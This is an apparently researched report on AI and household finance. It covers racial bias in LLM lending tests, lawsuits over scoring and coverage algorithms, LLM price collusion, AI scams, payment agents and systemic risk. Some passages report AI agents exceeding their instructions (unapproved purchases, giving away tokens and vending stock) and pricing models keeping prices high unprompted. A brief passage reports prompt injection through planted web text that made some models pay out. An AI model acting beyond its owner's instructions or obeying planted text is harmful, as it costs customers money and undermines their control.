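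The researchers repeated the main test on seven other models from 2023 and 2024, and every one recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers for only 74% of Black applicants but nearly all white applicants. Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models from the same period. When given a detailed application, four produced a larger racial gap in interest rates than Cook and Kazinnik's benchmark from real lending. They worry that an instruction such as "use no bias" hides the problem without removing it. They instead adjusted the model's internal calculations directly, which cut the gap by a third on average and by 70% at best.

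Most of the newer models tested did not favour white applicants over Black ones, at least when race was easy to spot. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma-3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved about 27% of applications under both Black and white names. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher on average than identical white ones, and 1.62 points higher in a parallel test on renting a flat. Fourteen of the 18 models rated Black borrowers higher, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. White men without degrees had the lowest average score in both tests.

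This resembles the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in hiring, but the differences are small, and a lower rating does not necessarily mean a refusal. Chupilkin also gave every borrower the same fairly sound finances, whereas the earlier gaps were widest for risky loans.

Agarwal and colleagues tested neighbourhood, a less direct signal of race than a name. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and copied each one, changing the location to a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same city region. Both versions stated the area's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. Three of four small open models refused the minority-area version more often. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 12 percentage points and reached 20.6 for Hispanic areas in New York. The same model showed the strongest preference for Black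 names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, so a test based on names can miss a bias that a test based on neighbourhoods finds, or even show the opposite.

The fourth model, from Mistral, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave vaguer reasons for minority areas. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons, which applicants need to correct mistakes or improve their next application. A finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often in some minority areas, although the prompt contained none.

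Instructions were much less reliable here than in Bowen and colleagues' test. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder of the law raised the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 4.1 points to 6.8. The set-up may explain part of this, because the researchers put the instructions in a format that most of the models were not trained on. The public data also lacked credit scores, which may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The models date from 2024, so the test does not show how the strongest current ones would treat the same applications.

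### Earnest and SafeRent

The student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, while federal regulators were moving away from disparate impact claims. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, attributes the risk of harm partly to "artificial intelligence (AI) models". The settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the original refinancing model as a scorecard whose facts and weights people had chosen.

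Until September 2017, one of those facts was the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two nurses with the same pay and debts could get different offers because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, and that it never tested its models for disparate impact.

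The allegations also covered decisions by Earnest's staff. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model on both approval and price without a written policy for exceptions, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Earnest then allegedly designed a later product's model at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions. Staff picked the reasons for a refusal from a menu that at times left out facts about education that the models used, so refused applicants could not always learn the real reason. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It must now test its lending models for discrimination every year.

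SafeRent's software scores prospective tenants for landlords. In 2021 it contributed to the rejection of Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher. Bedayn (2024) reports in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that she sent references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome". Louis eventually found a flat in a less desirable area that cost $200 more.

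Her lawsuit alleged that the score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers. The public housing authority pays on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent, according to her lawyers at Cohen Milstein. At that rate, the tenant would pay about $405 of a $1,500 rent. A score that ignores the voucher estimates the wrong risk, much as the hospital software did when it used cost to measure illness. The suit argued that the error fell hardest on Black and Hispanic voucher holders, who tend to have lower credit scores.

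SafeRent argued that it could not be liable because landlords made the final decision, a defence similar to Workday's. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the reply Louis received suggests that her landlord's agent did not see the decision as its own. Louis's rejection is documented, but SafeRent settled for $2.275 million in November 2024, before any court decided whether the score discriminated. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not evidence or an admission of wrongdoing. For the next five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

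### An algorithm for care after hospital

The main pending case on insurance concerns wrongful denial of care, not discrimination. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. They allege that a tool called nH Predict overrode doctors' decisions and led the insurer to cut off care that patients needed after leaving hospital (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

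UnitedHealth's health services company, Optum, replies that the tool only helps staff, families and carers to plan, and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The dispute is about how closely staff followed the forecast. The news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If staff had to meet such a goal, the forecast would in practice have set the length of most stays, regardless of who signed the decision.

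In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about the nH Predict tool and its claims process. These documents could show how often staff kept patients in care longer than the tool had projected. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs want compensation for members who, they argue, overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct. The two sides were still gathering evidence when it was filed in August 2026.

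## How do pricing software, scams and AI agents cost people money?

AI also costs people money when they have not applied for anything. Shops and landlords set prices with software, criminals use AI to run scams, and a customer's own AI agent may buy the wrong thing. Scams have the clearest official loss figure, with Americans reporting losses of $893 million in 2025 in cases that mentioned AI. The evidence on pricing comes mainly from experiments, a few market studies and a settled lawsuit. The evidence on agents comes mainly from a handful of unusual cases.

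### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Competition keeps prices down because a seller can win customers by undercutting its rivals. Competitors who agree not to undercut each other are breaking competition law. Algorithmic collusion is the possibility that pricing programs learn to keep prices high even though nobody designed them to and the sellers never agreed to it.

Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested this in 2020 in a simulated market that later researchers have reused. In its simplest form, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set a new price every round. A seller's sales depend on both prices:

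sales = 100 × x/(x + y + 1)

Here x is e^((2 − own price)/0.25), y is the same expression with the rival's price, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Profit is sales × (own price − 1).

| Situation | Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both keep prices high | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
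| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

If B never reacted, A would gain 7.3 a round by undercutting. Suppose instead that B responds to any cut by charging 1.47 for one round, after which both return to 1.92. A's best price in that round is also 1.47. Over the two rounds, A earns 41.0 + 22.2 = 63.2 if it cuts its price and 67.4 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to cut, and customers keep paying 1.92.

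Calvano's sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of how good each price is after each recent history of prices, and updates it every round:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next round)

The number a sets how fast the program learns, and d sets how much weight it gives future profit. Undercutting brings a good profit this round, but if the rival tends to retaliate, the next round's profit is poor, and the last term lowers the estimate for undercutting. After long training, the programs kept prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds, although nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts.

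### Language models as price setters

Critics doubted that this would matter outside the laboratory, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. LLMs, however, come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds at a time. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

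The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. When the prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. Prices were considerably lower when the prompt instead said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law. The result also held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

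To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reran the simulations from an earlier point, replacing a model's plans with a warning about price wars, and the model set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such warnings in a model's plans affect its prices, though it does not explain why the models write them.

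Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how sellers set up their agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that LLMs could keep prices high when they chose a price every round and saw their rivals' past prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own profits and occasionally chose a range of prices, with a probability for each. One likely reason is that agents can't easily retaliate against price cuts they don't see.

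Whether sellers keep prices high also depends on their patience, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which uses a mathematical model and experiments on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1. In the example above, the round of punishment costs A 11.5. If A values next round's profit at only half of this round's, that loss counts as about 5.8, less than the 7.3 it gains by undercutting. A therefore cuts its price, unless it expects a longer price war. Real companies differ in patience, so high prices may be harder to sustain among them than between two copies of one model.

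Field evidence on LLM pricing is scarce because companies have only just begun to use it, but there is more on older pricing software. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose only when both used the software. This fits algorithmic collusion better than the software simply helping each station to price well, since a station using it alone would then have gained too. Fish and colleagues also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than others, but those firms may have differed in other ways.

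### RealPage and the rent

The best-known legal case about pricing software involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage based these recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords, and that some of the software's features limited rent cuts. It also alleged that competing managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. The case did not depend on programs learning to collude.

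Suppose a landlord with five empty flats sees only the rents his neighbours advertise. He may suspect that they are quietly offering discounts, and cut his own rent to keep up. If software that uses data on what the neighbours' tenants actually pay recommends keeping his rent where it is, he has less reason to cut, and the neighbours get similar recommendations based on his data. Even a simple formula could have this effect, because the effect comes from the shared rent data.

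RealPage settled in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old, and to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices. It also accepted a monitor for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025). The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). By July, the court had also issued a final consent judgment for LivCor, one of the landlords.

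RealPage's software can no longer use rivals' current leases, so the law firm Taft seems too dismissive in calling the federal case "much ado about nothing" and telling landlords they could mostly carry on as before (*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*). But many landlords may still use recommendations from the same models, trained on last year's confidential data. The settlement also doesn't establish how much extra rent tenants paid, if any.

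### Individual prices and pay

Software can also charge each customer a different price. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and of 100 potential customers, 60 would pay up to $30 and 40 up to $50. The most profitable single price is $30, which makes the seller $2,000. If software can tell the two groups apart, the seller can charge the second group $50 and still charge the first $30. The seller's profit rises to $2,800, and the 40 customers in the second group each pay $20 more.

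If 40 customers will pay at most $30 and 60 will pay at most $50, the seller's best single price is $50, which the first group won't pay. Individual pricing lets that group buy at $30 without raising the price for anyone else. Whether customers lose overall therefore depends on how much they are willing to pay and what the seller would otherwise have charged.

Evidence from online shops is hard to interpret because a shopper normally sees only her own price. If two people are shown different prices, the shop may have profiled them, but it may also have been testing prices at random or have changed them between the two visits. Mortgages are a possible example of profiling, since lenders may charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

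Companies can use the same method to set wages. A delivery or ride-hailing platform that can predict the lowest pay each worker will accept does not need to offer more. Veena Dubal, an American law professor, coined the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" in 2023 for paying workers different amounts for the same work in this way. To establish that a platform does this, researchers would need its records of which facts about the worker went into each offer, because changes in demand and traffic can also produce different offers for similar trips.

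### Cheaper scams

Criminals use AI to create fake social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices, and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A cloned voice makes an old scam, such as a call from a grandson who needs bail, more believable. Automated conversation mostly saves labour, because a romance or investment scam can require weeks of friendly messages, which used to limit how many victims one person could work on.

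Suppose one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $4,000, so the average call earns $4. If a human caller costs $5 a call, the scam loses money. If software makes the calls for 10 cents each, the scam makes $3.90 a call, and it would still make a profit with one success in 30,000 calls. AI can therefore increase fraud even if it is less persuasive than a human con artist.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related cases separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of about a million complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses (PPC Land). The AI-related cases had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, partly because they included so many investment scams, which accounted for $632 million. AI featured in only about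 7% of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams.

People over 60 reported $7.7 billion of the total losses, 37% more than in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These figures don't support attributing that rise, or the 26% rise in losses overall, mainly to AI. Even if there had been no AI-related fraud in 2024, the $893 million in AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of the roughly $4.3 billion overall increase.

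The bureau says its AI count may be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". Victims often can't tell that a voice was cloned or that software wrote the messages, and many never report the crime. But the $893 million is the documented loss in all cases where AI came up. Some of these victims would have fallen for a human caller or a badly forged document, so the share of the loss that AI caused is unknown.

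Who bears the loss from a scam depends partly on the country. British banks must reimburse customers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a payment, as the security company Callsign notes. American law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card (Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025)). Those limits generally don't apply when a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money.

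### When an agent can spend

An AI agent with access to an account can lose money even when no thief is involved. Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the request, makes a bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Perhaps more often, an agent will follow its instructions and still choose badly. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

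Strangers can also mislead an AI agent by planting text on web pages it reads. The agent may treat that text as an instruction from its owner. Researchers at the security firm Zscaler found live attempts to do this, and in controlled tests they manipulated four of 26 AI models into making payments, according to Callsign, which sells fraud protection to banks. A customer has no easy way of knowing whether her agent's model is vulnerable.

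After an AI agent buys something, it may be impossible to tell what the customer agreed to. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt when its owner asked it only to find one. The payment records show the charge but not the owner's request, because each company can check only its own part of the transaction.

Banks have the same difficulty before a payment goes out. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major American banks were finding unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually shared their passwords, against the banks' rules, but some agents seemed to act beyond their instructions. Morgan Stanley, which has begun to block outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms. In November Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that banks cannot always verify an agent's identity or whether the customer authorized it,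 and warned that many agents moving deposits at once could speed up a bank run (Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026)). He described attempts that banks had reported but did not say how many accounts were affected.

The known losses are mostly from experiments and cryptocurrency. Besides the trading bot that reportedly sent away $200,000 in tokens after a message in Morse code, they include:

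- In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all the tokens in its wallet, worth roughly $450,000 by its owner's account (pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). The owner blames a session reset that made the agent forget something. ForkLog quotes a user who suspected that it had meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52.439 million. The token was obscure, so the owner might never have been able to sell at that price.
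- Anthropic let AI agents run vending machines in offices and newsrooms. Customers talked them into giving away stock, and the losses came to more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).
- Two agents that got stuck for 11 days ran up more than $47,000 in charges for the use of AI models (DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*). The same article mentions a user's unconfirmed claim that an agent had signed him up to a $2,997 course.

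These cases show that agents can lose real money, but the owners were mostly enthusiasts or researchers who had chosen to take the risk. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent makes a costly mistake.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the customer in his example. Goodwin explains that American law is more varied than that. It limits a customer's losses only when a payment is unauthorised, and a customer who gives an agent her password has usually authorised what it does.

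| Payment | Rule when an agent oversteps | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account, including by debit card | The law presumes that the customer authorised it if she gave the agent her credentials | Customer |
| Credit card | The customer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | Merchant |
| Wire transfer | It binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith | Customer |

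The same mistake can therefore cost the customer the full amount or nothing, depending on how the agent paid. A small shop may lose money even if it did nothing wrong, because it lacks the bargaining power to pass the risk to the agent's provider. Whether the customer can recover the money from the provider is largely unsettled. Courts would have to look at what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

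Payment companies are writing their own rules on who is responsible for an AI agent's transactions, and the rules differ. Visa holds the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the newsletter TinyFish, while American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network (The Paypers). The broker Robinhood keeps an agent's funds in a separate account with spending limits and an off switch, but leaves the risk with the customer (American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do, which would give customers, shops and banks some evidence in disputes.

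## Could AI destabilise the financial system?

A scam or a mistaken purchase by an AI agent hurts one household, but systemic risk requires many losses at once or one loss that spreads. AI could cause either if many banks depend on the same software, or if thousands of trading programs or agents make the same move within minutes. This risk is still a projection, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results. The borrowing that pays for AI's data centres and chips is already large and poses a separate danger.

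### Four weak points

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) names four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and models that firms understand or manage poorly.

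Banks can easily underestimate their dependence on suppliers. A bank might buy its fraud checks, credit scoring and customer service software from three different vendors. If all three rent the same LLM from the same cloud company, one outage stops all three services, there and at every other bank that made similar choices. The FSB notes that some global technology companies now offer both the models and the infrastructure to run them, which gives them control over more of the supply chain.

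*Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in November 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that the technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

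A cyberattack becomes a systemic problem when it stops money from moving. A bank that expects $5 billion from other banks at noon and owes $5 billion at one o'clock may be unable to pay if an attack blocks the incoming payments, even though it has lost no money. The banks waiting for its payment then have the same problem. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that advanced AI models have heightened banks' fears of such a disruption, and that these fears helped draw the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, into AI policy.

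After its members met in June 2026, the FSB warned that powerful new models may sharply increase cyber risks, and that rushed or poorly executed patches may add to those risks. In August its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, told banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

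The last weakness covers bad data, models and oversight. For example, a lender may train a model to predict loan defaults on data from ten years of low unemployment, then find in the next recession that its forecasts are far too optimistic. The lender may notice the problem in advance if it can see how the model works, but otherwise it may not find out until it loses money. One lender's mistake mostly hurts that lender, but if many lenders make the same mistake, they could all run short of capital at once.

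Regulators know little about how far any of this has gone. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. The FSB also found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, and their use of it in critical functions appeared limited.

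### Why similar traders are dangerous

Markets are usually fairly calm because traders disagree. Some sell while others buy, so most of the orders cancel out. To see how much the calm depends on this, suppose each of N traders places a random order with mean zero and variance σ², where positive orders are purchases and negative ones are sales. Suppose also that any two traders' orders have correlation ρ.

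The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The standard deviation, the square root of this, measures how lopsided trading typically is.

| Correlation (ρ) | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ |
| 0.05 | 0.24σ | 0.22σ |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |

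With 100 independent traders, the typical imbalance per trader is a tenth of what it would be with one trader. A correlation of 0.5 between traders makes it seven times as large, and adding another 9,900 traders barely reduces it. Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the imbalance among 100 traders.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, make a much more general version of this argument about AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a flaw in a shared model as a shock that hits every agent built on it, so adding more agents cannot reduce the risk below a certain level. They conclude that regulators have to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. But their numbers are only illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real markets as the central open problem.

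Human traders also read the same news and sometimes panic together. AI makes markets more fragile only if it makes trading decisions more correlated than they would be with people in charge.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Herding means ignoring one's own information and imitating other investors. Economists study it with a trading game. In a simplified version, an asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. Traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price adjusts to reflect the information in those trades.

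The price starts at $50. If the first trader buys, she probably got a good hint, so the price rises to $70. Suppose the second trader gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out, so he should value the asset at $50 and sell. If he copies her instead, he pays $70 for something worth $50 on average.

An information cascade occurs when traders disregard their own private hints and act on what others have done. In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment on such cascades with 32 financial professionals. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four LLMs instructions closely matching those in the earlier experiment and averaged the results. They counted a decision as rational if it was based on the private hint.

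| | LLMs | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the game. The LLMs herded less than the professionals, and when they disregarded their own hints, they traded against the market trend. Hansen and Lee suggest that markets might have fewer bubbles if people take more of their investment advice from such models.

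However, the models were too independent. Other people's trades contain information that the price sometimes does not fully reflect. If the price in the game stayed at $50 after two purchases, a third trader with a bad hint should still buy, because two good hints outweigh one bad one and the asset is worth $70 on average. The LLMs tended to miss such opportunities. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models did follow others when this was profitable, though still not readily. A bank would probably tune its models similarly, so the first results may understate how much commercial versions would herd. Even profitable herding can speed up a price movement and make it overshoot.

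The researchers also varied the colours of the game's hints, which were originally neutral. Making good hints green and bad ones red changed little, but with the colours reversed, the models made very few rational decisions. A human trader might also be confused by this, but if thousands of agents run on one model, an oddly labelled data feed could cause them all to make mistakes at the same moment.

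The four models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and one of Amazon's Nova) date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Other experiments have produced a mixed picture:

- *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put LLMs in a type of market where human participants tend to create bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies.
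- *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders show many of the behavioural patterns known from human investors, and act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do.
- In a simulation called TwinMarket, with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimistic beliefs spread until they became self-fulfilling bubbles, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The survey also describes Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts.
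- *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that LLM traders lost their stabilising effect when they shared an information environment. If they all relied on misleading information, the market could be less stable than one with only uninformed, random traders. The agents' correlation also grew with the models' capability.

These findings are compatible because AI traders can herd less than people and still have a higher ρ. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own hint and tested whether it would copy the others. In a real market, many agents using the same model might read the same news story and all decide to sell without copying each other. That isn't herding by the narrow definition, and Hansen and Lee explicitly leave it aside.

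Nobody has measured which effect is larger in practice. Economists have standard methods for detecting herding in trading records, but none of the studies in the survey applied them to live trading by AI agents. There may be little such trading to measure yet. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)). He warned that traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data could react in the same way, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely.

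### Do they collude?

Trading programs might also learn to jointly limit how much they trade, much as pricing programs can learn not to undercut each other. Suppose two investment funds both know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares the funds buy between them pushes the price up by $1, and both funds pay the final price for all their shares.

| Situation | Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
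|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the best it can alone | 3,333 | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,100 | $11,100 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Only B holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,100 | $9,400 |

The two funds do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Holding back also leaves the price further from the true value of $110, so other investors learn less from it.

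*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether programs would resist that temptation. In its simulated market, several informed speculators trade repeatedly, each time in a new asset. The other participants are "noise" traders, who trade at random; investors who ignore short-term news; and a market maker, who sets the price. Each speculator is a separate program that learns by trial and error, using the same Q-learning method as the sellers in Calvano's experiment. It sees the previous asset's price and value and the current asset's value, but never its rivals' orders.

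The programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition, across a wide range of market conditions and without communicating. One of the two ways they did this arose where there was little noise and plenty of investors ignored short-term news, so the programs could tell from the price whether they had all held back. They traded cautiously as long as prices moved moderately. After a large move, they all traded aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had bought too much.

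In noisier markets the price was a poor guide to what rivals had done, so this punishment broke down. Profits stayed high anyway because of a flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose a program tries a large purchase just as random traders happen to be buying too. It pays a high price, earns little, and lowers its estimate of what large purchases earn. It then stops making them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. But if it overrates a trade, it keeps making that trade until poor results lower its estimate. Dou and colleagues call the first route to high profits "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

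Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. He has a point about the word, and it matters in court. Dou and colleagues say that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so it largely fails to cover programs like theirs. But other investors lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called. The larger limitation is that the study only simulated trading by simple programs. The harm it describes is also a lasting loss to other investors from less accurate prices, not a crash.

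### Could AI agents start a bank run?

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once even if its loans are sound. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $12 billion in cash, and needs a day to raise more. If nervous customers withdraw $5 billion a day, it has over two days to act. If AI agents manage a fifth of the deposits and respond to the same signal, they could withdraw $20 billion within minutes, leaving the bank $8 billion short.

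Barr described this danger in his speech *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves. An AI agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of strain at the bank and move the money at once, leaving the bank and its regulators little time to respond. In June, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told American banking regulators that with such agents Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, could have collapsed in seconds instead of hours (Banking Dive).

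AI agents that moved deposits to earn more interest would affect banks differently from agents that moved them because a bank showed signs of strain. The investment firm Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* puts the average interest rate on American checking accounts at 0.1% and the rates on alternatives at 3.3% to 5.0%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year against at least $330. Customers of Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest, according to the Financial Times, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3.3% on all of that would cost the three banks about $53 billion a year. Customers would gain what the banks lost, and a bank could keep its deposits by offering a better rate, but that would not work if its customers thought it was failing.

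Experts consider such a run possible but unlikely soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is (Crosman, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, 2026). Banks are adding to the hurdles by limiting what outside agents can do (International Business Times, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, 2026). Deposit insurance should also help, since a household with less than $250,000 in an American bank has little reason to move its money, and neither would an agent that understands the rules and acts for it. Uninsured deposits belong mostly to companies and wealthy people, as did most of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank.

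The experts and Barr can both be right, since they are describing the present and he is describing what could happen as agents spread. Depositor inertia is a weak long-term defence because it disappears once an agent moves money automatically. Barr wants safeguards including technical limits on what agents can do and a check that the customer has agreed to each specific action, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech. Asking every customer to confirm a large transfer would also slow a run, but it would remove some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

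### Circuit breakers and other defences

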